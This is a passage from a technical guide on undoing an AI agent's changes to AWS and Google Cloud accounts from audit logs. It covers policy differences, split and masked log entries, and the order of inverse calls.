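If the agent patched the source range, the March entry contains the old range, and the inverse is a patch that sets it back to 10.0.0.0/8. If the agent deleted the rule, the engineer starts with the March request, applies the May patch, and sends the result to `insert`. The recreated rule admits port 22 from 10.0.0.0/8 with priority 900 and can reuse the old name.

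Copying the March request without the May patch would restore the wrong priority. That could change which traffic gets through, because Google applies the rule with the lower priority number when two rules conflict.

### Reversing a change to an access policy

Google Cloud controls access to a resource with a policy, which consists mainly of bindings. A binding gives a role (a set of permissions) to one or more members, such as users or the service accounts that programs run under. `SetIamPolicy` replaces the whole policy, so a caller who wants to give one person one role must also send all the existing bindings.

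`SetIamPolicy` overwrites the existing policy, as AWS's `PutBucketPolicy` does, but Google's audit entry can also contain `policyDelta`, a list of the differences between the old and new policies. In Google Cloud's sample entry, from 27 May 2019, the `policyDelta` has one item, with the action `ADD`, the role `roles/logging.privateLogViewer` and the member `user@example.com`. To reverse the call, an engineer removes that member from that role.

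In the following constructed entry, an agent makes a deployment program an editor and takes the viewer role away from a user named Ben:

```
methodName: SetIamPolicy
resourceName: projects/example-project
request: { policy: { bindings: [ ... ] } }
serviceData: { policyDelta: { bindingDeltas: [
  { action: ADD, role: roles/editor,
    member: serviceAccount:deploy@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com },
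  { action: REMOVE, role: roles/viewer, member: user:ben@example.com } ] } }
```

The engineer reads the current policy, removes the binding marked `ADD`, restores the one marked `REMOVE`, and writes the result with `SetIamPolicy`.

To see why this works, treat a policy as a set of role-and-member pairs. Let *P*₀ be the policy before the agent's call, *A* the pairs it added and *R* the pairs it removed. The agent's call produced

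*P*₁ = (*P*₀ ∖ *R*) ∪ *A*.

Since *A* contains only pairs that were absent from *P*₀, and *R* only pairs that were present, swapping them gives back the old policy:

*P*₀ = (*P*₁ ∖ *A*) ∪ *R*.

The entry and the resulting policy therefore leave only one possible before-state.

It may be tempting to write *P*₀ back as a whole, but someone may have granted access since. If a colleague has added a set of pairs *L*, the current policy is *P*₁ ∪ *L*. Applying the swapped differences to it gives *P*₀ ∪ *L*, which keeps the colleague's grants, whereas writing back *P*₀ erases them. Suppose the colleague made Chloe a viewer after the agent's call:

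| Policy | Viewers | Editors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's call | Ana, Ben | None |
| After the agent's call | Ana | Deployment program |
| After the colleague's grant | Ana, Chloe | Deployment program |
| Result of writing back the old policy | Ana, Ben | None |
| Result of swapping the differences | Ana, Ben, Chloe | None |

Swapping can still go wrong if a colleague has since decided that the deployment program should have the editor role. Because the program already has the role, that decision may not appear in the policy, and the reversal would remove the role.

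### When the policy difference is missing

`policyDelta` is in the deprecated `serviceData` field, and exported logs don't always preserve it. *Mind the Gap*, by the security company Permiso, describes turning off audit logging for all services in a Google Cloud organization. This is also a `SetIamPolicy` call, because the policy contains the logging settings. In Logs Explorer, Google's log viewer, the entry had a full `policyDelta` with the action `REMOVE` and the service `allServices`. In the copy exported to an analytics platform, which had the same `insertId` and timestamp, `policyDelta` was empty. The exported entry for a role change, from the same service and method, was intact.

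The events Permiso describes show that an empty `policyDelta` doesn't prove that the policy stayed the same, but they are too few to show how often the field is empty despite a change. Before concluding that a call needs no reversal, an engineer should look up the original entry in Logs Explorer. The engineer should also check for changes to logging settings, because a program that restores only the role bindings would leave audit logging off.

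If the original entry is no longer available, the engineer may be able to compute the difference from logged `SetIamPolicy` responses, which normally contain the resulting policy. The response to the previous successful call on the same resource shows the policy before the change. Comparing the two responses produces *A* and *R*, provided that both are complete and the log includes every change between them.

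The differences are sometimes in `metadata` instead of `serviceData`. For BigQuery tables and datasets, Google's conversion software also reads them from `metadata`. Google recommends `metadata` for new uses, but Permiso found that after 21 January 2026 Google added Cloud Storage to its list of services that use `serviceData`, so a program that builds inverse calls should check both fields.

### The etag check

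A colleague might also change the policy between the engineer's read and write. Google Cloud guards against this with an etag, which it defines as an "opaque value that uniquely identifies a version or generation of a resource." Reading a policy returns its current etag, which the engineer includes in the `SetIamPolicy` call. If the policy has since changed, the etags don't match and Google rejects the write. The engineer then reads the new policy, applies the swapped differences to it and tries again. Without an etag, the call overwrites the existing policy.

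The etag check protects only changes made after the read. Suppose an engineer reads the policy, keeps its etag, and replaces all its bindings with old ones from the log. The etag is current, so Google accepts the write, and Chloe loses her access.

To safely restore the whole old policy, the engineer would need to include the etag from the response to the agent's call, if the log contains it. Google would then accept the write only if nobody had changed the policy since the agent did.

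### Joining the entries of a long-running operation

Creating a server or deleting a cluster can take minutes. Google accepts such a request, returns a response straight away and finishes the work in the background. It logs one entry when the operation starts and another when it completes. For the Google equivalent of call B, which started a server, shortened entries might look like this:

```
First entry
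  operation: { id: operation-77, producer: compute.googleapis.com, first: true }
  authenticationInfo: { principalEmail: agent@example.com }
  methodName: v1.compute.instances.insert
  resourceName: projects/example-project/zones/us-central1-a/instances/web-2
  request: { name: web-2, machineType: e2-standard-4, ... }

Last entry
  operation: { id: operation-77, producer: compute.googleapis.com, last: true }
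  methodName: v1.compute.instances.insert
  resourceName: projects/example-project/zones/us-central1-a/instances/web-2
  status: {}
```

The two entries have different `insertId` values but the same operation ID and producer (the service that created the ID), so the engineer has to match them by those two fields.

The first entry for an operation contains the request. Google Cloud's *Migrating from activity logs to audit logs*, a guide for users of an older log format, equates entries marked `first` with the old "API call" events and entries marked `last` with the old "operation done" events. The cluster deletion in Sekoia.io's collection is the last entry for its operation. It contains the cluster's name, its location and an empty `status`, but no request or caller, so a search for everything an agent's account did would miss it.

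The engineer needs the first entry for the arguments of the inverse call and the last one to confirm that the operation finished. What to do next depends on which entries turn up:

| Entries found | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| First and last | The operation ended | Check the last entry's `status`, then use the first entry's request |
| One entry marked both `first` and `last` | The operation finished immediately or failed | Check `status` |
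| First only | The operation is still running, or the closing entry has not arrived | Read the resource's current state |
| Last only | The search missed the first entry | Search by operation ID, without filtering by caller |

Some services omit the `operation` field when an operation fails, so a failed long-running operation can look like an ordinary call. Agents may also check on or cancel an operation, and Google generally logs those calls separately under method names such as `google.longrunning.Operations.GetOperation`. The checks need no reversal, but a cancellation may have left the operation half done, so the engineer should inspect the resource before building an inverse call.

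### Comparing the two providers

| Kind of change | CloudTrail entry | Google Cloud entry |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The response usually supplies the server-assigned identifier needed for deletion | The resource name, request or response supplies the name; a long-running operation's request is in its first entry |
| Modification | The request supplies the new value; a few responses also supply the old one | The request supplies the new value; `policyDelta` supplies the difference for access policies; `resourceOriginalState` may supply old values |
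| Deletion | The request identifies the resource; a few responses describe what AWS removed | The resource name identifies the target; `resourceOriginalState` may supply its configuration |

Both providers' entries usually contain enough to reverse a creation. For modifications and deletions, Google's format would be clearly better if its services filled `resourceOriginalState`. Without that field, an engineer on either cloud has to get the resource's previous state from earlier entries or another source.

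Access policies are the main exception. The CloudTrail entry for call D lacks the text of the policy that the agent deleted. On Google Cloud, the nearest equivalent to that deletion would be removing a role from a service account. If the `policyDelta` for that call is intact, it contains the role and the member, so the engineer could restore the access using that entry and the current policy.

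## Request data that the log omits, hides or never records

Earlier log entries don't always contain everything the caller sent, so an engineer may not find an old value there. The provider may have dropped a payload because it was too large, masked part of it because it was secret, or never logged the call. The cause determines where else to look. For example, Google sometimes splits a large payload across several entries, which the engineer can rejoin, but searching the log won't recover a password that was never written to it.

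### Payloads over the size limit

CloudTrail limits `requestParameters` and `responseElements` to 100 KB each and omits the entire content of either field if it exceeds that limit. It shortens some other oversized fields instead, such as error messages over 1 KB.

Most configuration calls are far below the limit, but a call that changes many resources at once, such as one terminating 1,000 servers, can exceed it. In compact JSON, each server takes about 37 bytes in the logged request (its identifier) and about 130 bytes in the response (its identifier and its states before and after). The request for 1,000 servers is therefore roughly 37 KB, which is within the limit, but the response is roughly 130 KB, which exceeds it. The engineer would know from the log which servers the agent terminated but not which of them had been running.

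CloudTrail Lake, AWS's service for storing and querying these logs, keeps events in "event data stores". Customers who use it can keep more request and response data by raising a store's maximum event size from 256 KB to 1 MB. AWS then omits a request or response only if it exceeds 100 KB and the whole event exceeds 1 MB. It cuts fields in a fixed order, with `responseElements` eighth and `requestParameters` ninth, so it cuts the response before the request. This order is bad for reversing a creation, which usually requires the identifier in the response.

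According to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, the service closed to new customers on 31 May 2026, though existing customers can continue to use it. AWS recommends its monitoring service CloudWatch instead, but its comparison of the two doesn't include a maximum event size.

### Reassembling a split Google Cloud entry

Google Cloud Logging splits audit entries that exceed its size limit. As Google Cloud's *Split audit log entries* explains, each piece has a `split` field with three values: a `uid` shared by all the pieces, an `index` that gives the piece's position, and `totalSplits`, the number of pieces.

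When Cloud Logging splits a log entry, it divides only the `request`, `response` and `metadata` fields and copies the others into every piece. A `policyDelta` in `serviceData` should therefore be complete in each piece, but one in `metadata` may be split across several.

Cloud Logging can cut a piece of text at any character. When it cuts a list, it pads the later piece with empty elements so that every element keeps its position. Here is a constructed `SetIamPolicy` response in two pieces, far shorter than a real one would be:

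```
First piece
  split: { uid: abc123, index: 0, totalSplits: 2 }
  response: { bindings: [ { role: roles/viewer,
    members: [ "user:ana@example.com", "user:ben@example.co" ] } ] }

Second piece
  split: { uid: abc123, index: 1, totalSplits: 2 }
  response: { bindings: [ {
    members: [ "", "m", "user:chloe@example.com" ] } ] }
```

To reassemble the entry, the engineer takes these steps:

1. Search for `split.uid="abc123"` and check that the number of pieces matches `totalSplits`.
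2. Sort the pieces by `split.index` and make a copy of the first one.
3. Go through the divided fields in each later piece. If the copy already has a field, append the new content to it. If not, add the field. For lists, do this element by element.
4. Remove the `split` field from the copy, and the `.0` from the end of its `insertId`.

The result lists three viewers, Ana, Ben and Chloe. An engineer who restored the policy from the first piece alone would leave out Chloe and give Ben's access to `ben@example.co`, an address on a different domain. Joining the two lists end to end would also be wrong, because it would produce five members, one of them blank.

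A search can miss part of a very large change if it filters out split log entries. The filter `split.totalSplits = 0` excludes all of them, and `split.index = 0` keeps only the first piece of each.

Reassembling an entry that Cloud Logging split doesn't recover values that the Google service had already omitted. Google Cloud allows services to omit values that are large, privacy-sensitive or present elsewhere in the entry. The engineer should therefore check fields such as `resourceName` and `metadata` for a missing value before looking outside the log.

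### Masked and missing secrets

Customers who launch a server on EC2, AWS's virtual server service, can pass it text called user data. Many operating system images run this text as a script when the server starts. It often contains passwords, although security guides advise against this.

AWS keeps user data out of CloudTrail. In an exercise from Cloud Security Lab Week's *Explore the Power and Pain of User-Data*, students launch a server with a made-up username and password in its user data, then open the log entry for the launch. The text is missing from the request parameters, but anyone with permission to read EC2 settings can see it in the AWS console.

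No log setting can reveal a value that CloudTrail shows as `<sensitiveDataRemoved>`. In *Show sensitive data in cloudwatch cloudtrail logs*, a question on AWS's help forum, a customer with administrator rights asks how to see such a value. An AWS expert replies that AWS doesn't pass sensitive information from user data to CloudTrail.

The customer was trying to see a change to termination protection, an on/off setting that prevents accidental deletion, so the masking may also cover harmless values. The operation was `ModifyInstanceAttribute`, as in call C, which means that log entries for it may not always contain the new value.

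For Lambda functions, AWS lists the parameters it omits:

| Operation | Omitted from the log |
|---|---|
| `CreateFunction` | `ZipFile` (the uploaded code) and `Environment` (the environment variables) |
| `UpdateFunctionCode` | `ZipFile` |
| `UpdateFunctionConfiguration` | `Environment` |
| `PublishLayerVersion` | `ZipFile` |

Environment variables are named settings that a program reads when it runs, such as a database address. If an agent changes that address, the log shows that someone updated the function's configuration, but the logged request contains neither the old address nor the new one. Searching earlier log entries doesn't help, because AWS omitted the variables from those too.

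Lambda code is sometimes easier to recover, because a caller can give the location of a file in a storage bucket instead of uploading the code with the request. AWS doesn't list that location among the fields omitted from the log, so the engineer may be able to find the file.

AWS describes its general approach to masking in *Redact sensitive data from CloudTrail logs*, its guidance for developers whose software sends events to CloudTrail. CloudTrail automatically removes fields that developers mark as sensitive. It can also remove fields whose names contain words like "password", but AWS tells developers not to rely on this alone.

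Under these rules, CloudTrail should hide the administrator password in a call that creates a database in RDS, AWS's relational database service. It should also hide the value in a call that stores a secret in Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. An engineer can check this, and see what appears in the log entry instead, by making each call in a test account with a dummy value.

Some changes can be reversed even when the log masks data. In AWS's sample entry for `CreateKeyPair`, which creates a key for logging in to servers, a placeholder replaces the private key in the response. Deleting the key pair requires only its name, which the entry still shows.

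Google's reference doesn't list the privacy-sensitive values that each service leaves out. Google also sometimes redacts the caller's email address, so a search for an agent's account may miss some of its calls.

### Rebuilding the server from call E

As AWS's sample termination entry shows, the log of call E identifies the web server but doesn't describe it. The engineer can use the identifier to find the `RunInstances` entry from the server's launch, if the log goes back far enough. A shortened, constructed entry might look like this:

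```
eventName: RunInstances
requestParameters:
  instancesSet: { items: [ { imageId: ami-0eee, minCount: 1, maxCount: 1,
    keyName: web-key } ] }
  groupSet: { items: [ { groupId: sg-0eee } ] }
  instanceType: t3.large
  blockDeviceMapping: { items: [ { deviceName: /dev/xvda,
    ebs: { volumeSize: 8, volumeType: gp2, deleteOnTermination: true } } ] }
  clientToken: 7f3a
  userData: <sensitiveDataRemoved>
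responseElements:
  instancesSet: { items: [ { instanceId: i-0eee,
    placement: { availabilityZone: us-east-2b },
    networkInterfaceSet: { items: [ { subnetId: subnet-0eee } ] },
    tagSet: { items: [ { key: Name, value: web-1 } ] } } ] }
```

The entry for a 2014 launch in AWS's *Amazon EC2 example two* and an abridged 2023 entry in KodeKloud's training page *Demo CloudTrail* give a good idea of which request data logs keep in practice.

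| Launch parameter | Where the log has it |
|---|---|
| System image | Request |
| Machine type | Request, or the response if the caller left it out |
| Firewall | Response, and the request if the caller chose one |
| Disk sizes, types and encryption | Request, if the caller set them |
| Name of the login key | Request and response |
| Data centre zone and subnet | Response |
| Tags | Response |
| Start-up script | Nowhere |

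The logged response can include settings that the request omits. In KodeKloud's entry, the request contains only the image, the number of servers and the login key, but the response adds the machine type, zone, subnet and firewall. The response is less useful for disks. In AWS's sample, the caller asked for two 8 GB disks, but the disk list in the response is empty. If a caller relies on the image's default disks, the entry may therefore not describe them at all.

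The engineer can copy these values into a new `RunInstances` call, but should leave out `clientToken` and `userData`. AWS uses `clientToken` to recognise repeats of the same request, and rejects a launch that reuses the token of a terminated server. `userData` should be left out because its real value is unknown.

The new server will have the right size, network and firewall, but how it works after that depends on the missing script. Suppose the script installed the web server software, downloaded the site's pages and set the database password. Without it, AWS would show the new server as "running" and the firewall would let visitors' requests through, but no program would respond to them. If the company had built the software into the system image instead, the server might need only the database password.

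The user data may also have been a short script that ran another one stored elsewhere. In the Cloud Security Lab exercise, each new student server used to run a set-up script kept in a storage bucket. In such a case, the log still hides the user data, but the set-up script may survive in the bucket.

### Why a placeholder must never go into an inverse call

A program that copies every field from the log into a new call would also copy the placeholder `<sensitiveDataRemoved>`. AWS accepts ordinary text as user data, so the server launch could well succeed. The placeholder isn't a valid script, so the server would run nothing at start-up, and the engineer would see no error. If the program sent the placeholder as a database password and AWS accepted it, the database would have a password that appears in AWS's public documentation.

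The program could also destroy a value that still exists. Suppose an agent replaces a server's start-up script, and the program tries to restore the old one by resending an earlier logged request. It would overwrite the agent's script with the placeholder from the log. The server would have neither version, and the engineer could no longer read the agent's script to work out what had changed.

When AWS omits a parameter without leaving a placeholder, the entry can look as if the caller never set it. A program that recreated a Lambda function from such an entry would leave out its environment variables. It's safer to list the parameters that AWS hides for each operation and have the program stop and ask for their values.

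### Calls and contents that never reach the log

CloudTrail logs every EC2 API call as a management event, but an agent can also make changes inside a server. If the agent connects through EC2 Instance Connect, CloudTrail logs a `SendSSHPublicKey` call with the server, the username and the public key. The commands the agent then runs don't go through AWS's API, so CloudTrail doesn't log them.

Calls on stored data go through the API, but both providers leave most of them out of their logs by default. AWS charges extra to log them, according to its *Logging data events*, and its free event history never includes them. Turning on the logging after a bad session doesn't record calls already made.

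For Cloud Storage, Google Cloud divides the operations as follows:

| Change | Logged by default? |
|---|---|
| Deleting a bucket | Yes |
| Changing a bucket's settings or access policy | Yes |
| Creating, moving or deleting a file | No |
| Automatic deletion under a lifecycle rule | No, and the customer can't turn it on |

A lifecycle rule tells Cloud Storage to delete files automatically, for example once they are a year old. An agent might well add one to cut storage costs. The log would record the change to the bucket's settings but not the deletion of thousands of files that followed. Removing the rule prevents further deletions but doesn't restore the deleted files. Google suggests using Cloud Storage's separate usage logs to track changes made by lifecycle rules.

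Even with data logging on, neither provider logs the old contents of an overwritten file. Google's log format excludes file contents, and Cloud Storage adds details to `request` and `response` only if the customer turns on "detailed audit logging mode". The log entries can still give the engineer a list of files to restore from a backup.

### Where a missing value may still be

Many of these values exist somewhere else, at least for a while:

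| Missing value | Where to look | When that copy is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up script | The live server's settings | When someone changes the script or terminates the server |
| Start-up script on a Linux server | `/var/lib/cloud/instance/user-data.txt` on its disk, or a snapshot of that disk | When someone deletes the disk and every snapshot |
| Lambda code or environment variables | A published version of the function, which is a fixed copy of its code and settings | When someone deletes that version or the function |
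| A secret in Secrets Manager | The previous version of the secret | When newer versions displace it, or after the secret's deletion becomes final |
| Text of a managed policy (a stand-alone AWS policy) | One of up to five stored versions | When someone deletes that version or the policy |
| An overwritten file | An older version, if the bucket keeps them, or a backup | When the retention period ends |

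For call E, the server no longer exists, and AWS deletes a server's main disk with it by default, so the engineer needs a snapshot or a copy of the script from outside AWS. Call D is no easier to reverse, because the agent deleted an inline policy and AWS doesn't keep old versions of inline policies.

Sometimes the engineer can restore a value without seeing it. If an agent stores a wrong password in Secrets Manager, the engineer can make the previous version current again by calling `UpdateSecretVersionStage` with the identifiers of the two versions. AWS never returns an RDS database password, so if no application or person has a copy, the engineer has to make a compensating call that sets a new password and update every program that uses it.

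The agent's own record of its tool calls may also help, because it should contain everything the agent sent, including values that AWS masked, and any old values it read before making a change. An engineer can search CloudTrail for such reads. Elastic's detection rule *AWS EC2 User Data Retrieval for EC2 Instance* looks for successful `DescribeInstanceAttribute` calls, which can return a server's user data. If the agent made such a call before terminating the web server, its record may contain the start-up script.

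### Why providers are right to mask secrets

Masking makes things harder for security teams as well as for anyone reversing changes. According to the Cloud Security Lab exercise, an investigator who needs to know whether a server's user data contained a password must have permission to read that data from the server, and must read it before anyone terminates the server.

Keeping passwords out of the log is still the right design. Far more people read logs than need to know passwords, and companies copy their logs to storage buckets, analytics platforms and outside security firms. Customers also can't edit CloudTrail's event history, so a password recorded there would remain for 90 days.

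AWS masks even some fields that normally hold nothing secret. AWS's *Why did GuardDuty report the finding HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS?* explains that when a sign-in fails because the username is wrong, CloudTrail replaces the name with `HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS`. AWS does this because people sometimes type their password into the username box, according to an AWS explanation quoted by Panther, a security-monitoring company.

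An agent's record of its tool calls can also expose secrets if it stores everything unmasked, so a company that keeps one to reverse changes should restrict access to it as tightly as access to a password store.

A simpler solution for start-up scripts is to keep each version in a code repository, with the passwords stored separately, and tag each server with the version it used. KodeKloud's sample shows that a server's tags appear unmasked in the `RunInstances` response. If the web server in call E had a tag such as `startup-script: web-v14`, the engineer could fetch that version and include it in the new launch.

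## Dependent resources and the order of inverse calls

Once an engineer has found the inverse calls and filled in their arguments, the calls still have to run in an order that the cloud provider will accept. The simplest method is to undo the calls one by one, starting with the newest. Sagas use this method, and so do some recent systems for AI agents, including two that *POLAR* (2026) describes. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step while it constructs a workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out, and an "Undo Agent" works back through the stack if a severity score shows that the repair should be undone.

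Undoing API calls in reverse order works cleanly for many short AWS sessions, but exceptions are common, and in some of them the attempt makes the situation worse. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) states that this method does not work on AWS, which is too sweeping.

### Why the opposite order often works

Cloud resources depend on each other, which limits the order in which both the agent and the engineer reversing its changes can make calls. AWS does not allow a network to be deleted while it contains servers, so an agent that removes both has to terminate the servers first. An engineer who reverses these calls in the opposite order recreates the network and then the servers, as AWS requires.

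The same is true when a call needs a resource to be in a certain state. AWS changes a server's machine type only while the server is stopped, so an agent that shrinks a running server makes three calls:

| Agent's call | Inverse call | Place in the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| `StopInstances` | `StartInstances` | Third |
| `ModifyInstanceAttribute` with the new type | `ModifyInstanceAttribute` with the old type | Second |
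| `StartInstances` | `StopInstances` | First |

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, by Daum, Torralba and colleagues, gives a short proof that a session can be reversed by undoing its calls from last to first, provided each call can be undone from the state it produced. Let *s*₀ be the state before the session and *s*ᵢ the state after the *i*-th of the agent's *n* calls. Suppose that for every call, some sequence of calls *u*ᵢ leads from *s*ᵢ back to *s*ᵢ₋₁. Running *u*ₙ first, then *u*ₙ₋₁, and so on down to *u*₁ takes the system from *s*ₙ back to *s*₀, because each sequence ends in the state from which the next one starts.

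A sequence *u*ᵢ may contain several actions, as in an example Daum and colleagues give from a standard planning test about air travel. Flying a plane to another city uses fuel, so flying it back returns the plane but not the fuel. The full reversal is to refuel, fly back and refuel again.

AWS often breaks the proof's conditions, so the proof doesn't contradict Weber and colleagues. The proof requires each sequence to restore the previous state exactly, but a recreated network has a new identifier. If the next inverse call tries to launch a server using the old network's identifier, AWS rejects the call even though the order is right. The proof also assumes that only the agent's calls change the system, but AWS's own services change accounts too.

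### When a one-for-one reversal fails

Some calls are easier to make than to reverse. Weber and colleagues give the example of attaching a disk to a running server. This causes no trouble, but detaching the disk might, because the server's operating system may be using it by then. The engineer first has to unmount the disk from inside the server or stop the server, and neither step reverses a call in the log.

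An engineer who stops the server to reverse one change may cause another. *Supporting Undoability in System Operations*, a later talk by Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), points out that starting a server does not exactly reverse stopping it, because properties such as a dynamically assigned IP address may not come back.

Reversing call C, which moved a server to a smaller machine type, can fail for a related reason. The session contains no `StopInstances` call, so the server must already have been stopped when the agent changed it. If someone has started it since, AWS will reject a `ModifyInstanceAttribute` call that restores the old type. The engineer then has to stop the server, change the type and start it again.

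A call can also fail because an earlier one hasn't finished. Suppose an agent creates a firewall and starts a server behind it. The engineer terminates the server and then deletes the firewall, which is the right order. But AWS responds to the termination request while the server is still "shutting-down", and it won't delete a firewall that a server is using. The engineer has to wait until the server's state is "terminated" before deleting the firewall.

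Slow operations can also make the order of the agent's own calls unclear. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a design for agent software that avoids this by waiting for each outside call to finish before sending the next. If the task fails, the software compensates the completed calls in reverse order. When an agent sends several calls at once, the order in which they take effect isn't guaranteed, and the first call sent may take effect last.

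Even in the constructed session, undoing the calls in strict reverse order could fail. Suppose the web server that the agent terminated in call E used the role whose policy it deleted in call D. Strict reverse order starts a replacement server before restoring the policy. The replacement runs its start-up script immediately, while the role still lacks its permissions, so any step that needs to read the invoices fails. The original server avoided this problem because it ran the script long before the session, when the role still had its permissions. The engineer should therefore restore the policy before starting the replacement, even though the agent deleted the policy before terminating the server.

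### Changes the agent never requested

When the agent terminated the web server in call E, AWS also deleted the server's main disk and detached its fixed IP address, without separate calls from the agent. To find such side effects, the engineer has to check the server's launch entry, which includes `deleteOnTermination: true` for the disk, and any later calls that attached resources to the server.

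Automatic scaling causes a more awkward problem, which Weber and colleagues raised in 2012. Suppose a scaling group (a set of servers whose number AWS adjusts automatically) has two servers. An agent raises the group's minimum size to six, and AWS's scaling service starts four more. The four launches come after the agent's call in the log, so an engineer who works backwards through it terminates the new servers first. The group is now below its minimum, so the service starts four replacements.

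The engineer has to restore the minimum before removing any servers. Lowering the minimum alone may not remove them, because the group also has a target size, which AWS raised to six along with the minimum. Once the engineer sets the target back to two, AWS terminates four servers. These could include the two originals, so the engineer should protect those from removal before lowering the target.

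It's generally better to reverse the agent's call and let the service adjust than to reverse the service's calls one by one. Log entries that list an AWS service as the caller help the engineer tell the two kinds of call apart. However, the service may also have started servers because traffic rose, and an engineer who attributes every launch to the agent could leave the website short of capacity.

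### Building a dependency graph from the log

A dependency graph shows which calls depended on which others. An engineer can build much of it by matching identifiers. If one call's response contains a new identifier and a later call's request uses it, the later call depended on the earlier one.

Suppose an agent sets up a server with an extra disk, and CloudTrail delivers the entries in this order:

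| Call | Identifiers in the request | New identifier in the response |
|---|---|---|
| `AttachVolume` | `vol-0ggg`, `i-0ggg` | None |
| `RunInstances` | `sg-0ggg` | `i-0ggg` |
| `CreateVolume` | None | `vol-0ggg` |
| `CreateSecurityGroup` | None | `sg-0ggg` |

The identifiers give these dependencies, with each arrow leading from a call to one that relied on it:

```
CreateSecurityGroup --> RunInstances --> AttachVolume
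CreateVolume -------------------------> AttachVolume
```

The engineer reverses a call only after reversing everything that relied on it. The engineer therefore detaches the disk first and can delete it at any point after that, but has to terminate the server before deleting the firewall. This leaves three equally good orders. The graph does not give every safe order. If detaching the disk from the running server causes trouble, terminating the server first would also free the disk.

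The graph is useful because the order of CloudTrail entries is unreliable. Yang and colleagues attribute this to timestamps that are too coarse and to logging services that collect events separately across services and regions. NSync therefore uses the content of the calls and the relationships between them instead of their sequence. It groups events by resource identifier, or by a pair of identifiers if the call attaches or detaches something. For example, the pair (`volume-1`, `instance-2`) might have the history "attach, detach, attach".

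An engineer can use the same pairs in earlier log entries to find what was connected to a deleted resource. For example, the network and firewall listed in a deleted server's launch entry must exist before the engineer starts a replacement.

An engineer who wants to reverse a whole session doesn't need to work out the order of several writes to the same setting. If an agent rewrites a policy three times within a second, one call that restores the text from before the session reverses all three changes.

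### Dependencies that leave no trace

Matching identifiers finds only the dependencies that appear in logged calls. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) warns that reads, writes and effects outside the system can all create dependencies that an agent's plan doesn't record. Cloud logs have similar gaps:

| Dependency | Why the log doesn't show it |
|---|---|
| A disk attached to a server years ago | The entry is older than the log |
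| A program on one server that uses a database on another | Their traffic doesn't go through the provider's API |
| A start-up script that contains another server's address | CloudTrail masks the script |
| A setting that the agent read and then copied elsewhere | CloudTrail omits the response to the read |

A resource can also depend on another being absent. If an agent deletes the table Music and creates a new table with the same name, the engineer has to delete the new table before recreating the old one. Customers choose table names, so a search for server-assigned identifiers would miss this dependency.

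*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) handles such cases by giving each operation a goal value of one if the intended object must exist exactly once, or zero if it must be gone. An operation can proceed only when the operations it depends on have reached their goal values. In this design, following the dependency graph in reverse is not enough to justify a step. The design also rejects tasks in which several operations change the same target, which rules out many ordinary sessions.

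*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* suggests combining declared dependencies with observed ones, and rechecking more of the system when the effects of a change are uncertain. For a cloud account, the declared dependencies could come from references between resources in Terraform code, and the observed ones from the API call log.

The paper also cites a precedent from database research, an algorithm called Delete and Rederive, which removes every result that a change might have affected and then restores those that still have other support. An engineer can use the same idea to plan the reversal of part of a session. Before deleting a firewall that the agent created, the engineer lists every server that uses it, then crosses off those that have a second firewall with the rules they need. The remaining servers need a replacement firewall before the deletion.

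### The order for call E

Call E consists of `TerminateInstances` followed by `ReleaseAddress`, so undoing it in reverse order means allocating an address and then starting a server. The website can still be unreachable after both calls succeed, because the new address doesn't point to the new server.

The missing step is `AssociateAddress`, which links the address to the server. AWS removed the old link automatically when the agent terminated the server, so `AssociateAddress` isn't the inverse of either call in E. The two entries also don't share an identifier, so to learn that the address was linked to this server, the engineer has to find the earlier `AssociateAddress` entry that contains both identifiers and check that nobody unlinked them before the session.

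The full order is:

```
1. AllocateAddress                       -> eipalloc-0new
2. RunInstances, with the old settings   -> i-0new, "pending"
3. DescribeInstances for i-0new, repeated until "running"
4. AssociateAddress, with eipalloc-0new and i-0new
```

The first two steps don't depend on each other, so the engineer could swap them. Starting with the address is slightly better because AWS limits how many an account can hold, and the engineer will find out whether the account has reached that limit before paying for a server. The third step is needed because AWS may reject the association while the server is still "pending". The fourth step takes both of its arguments from responses to earlier calls in the reversal, so it can't be written in full beforehand.

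If `RunInstances` times out, the engineer shouldn't simply repeat it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* notes that a call that timed out may already have taken effect, and a retry can duplicate it, which here would mean paying for two web servers. The engineer can check for a new server first, or retry with the same `clientToken` so that AWS recognises the repeat.

### Searching for a way back with a planner

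Working out such an order by hand is manageable for one server but tedious for twenty. Weber and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, wanted to give AWS an "undo button". Their system compares the account's current state with an earlier one and searches for calls that would restore the earlier state, rather than reversing a list of calls.

The system uses AI planning, a branch of AI that is much older than language models. A planner takes a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Data61 (2014), the research group that released the tool, describes how it works in practice:

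1. Before making changes, the administrator types `aws-checkpoint`, and the tool records the state of the account's resources.
2. The administrator makes the changes. If they work, `aws-commit` confirms them. If not, the administrator types `aws-rollback`.
3. The tool records the present state of the resources and translates both states into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format for planning problems.
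4. A planner called FastForward receives the present state as its start, the checkpoint as its goal, and a model of the available AWS commands.
5. The tool converts the resulting plan into a script and runs it.

A state is a list of facts. *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*, a patent by two members of the group (Wada and Weber, 2016), gives the example `machine-has-size(i-d21fa486, m1.small)`, which records one server's machine type. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

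In the simplest version, each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it makes true, add(*a*), and a set it makes false, del(*a*). The action can run in state *s* if *s* contains all of pre(*a*). The new state is then

*s′* = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) ∖ del(*a*).

A server might have been running as an m5.xlarge at the checkpoint but now be running as a t3.small. Only the change-size action can restore the old type, and its precondition is that the server is stopped. Stopping it makes "running" false, but the goal requires "running" to be true, so the plan has to be stop, change size, start. The plan doesn't depend on how the server became a t3.small, so it is the same even if the log is out of order or another service made the change.

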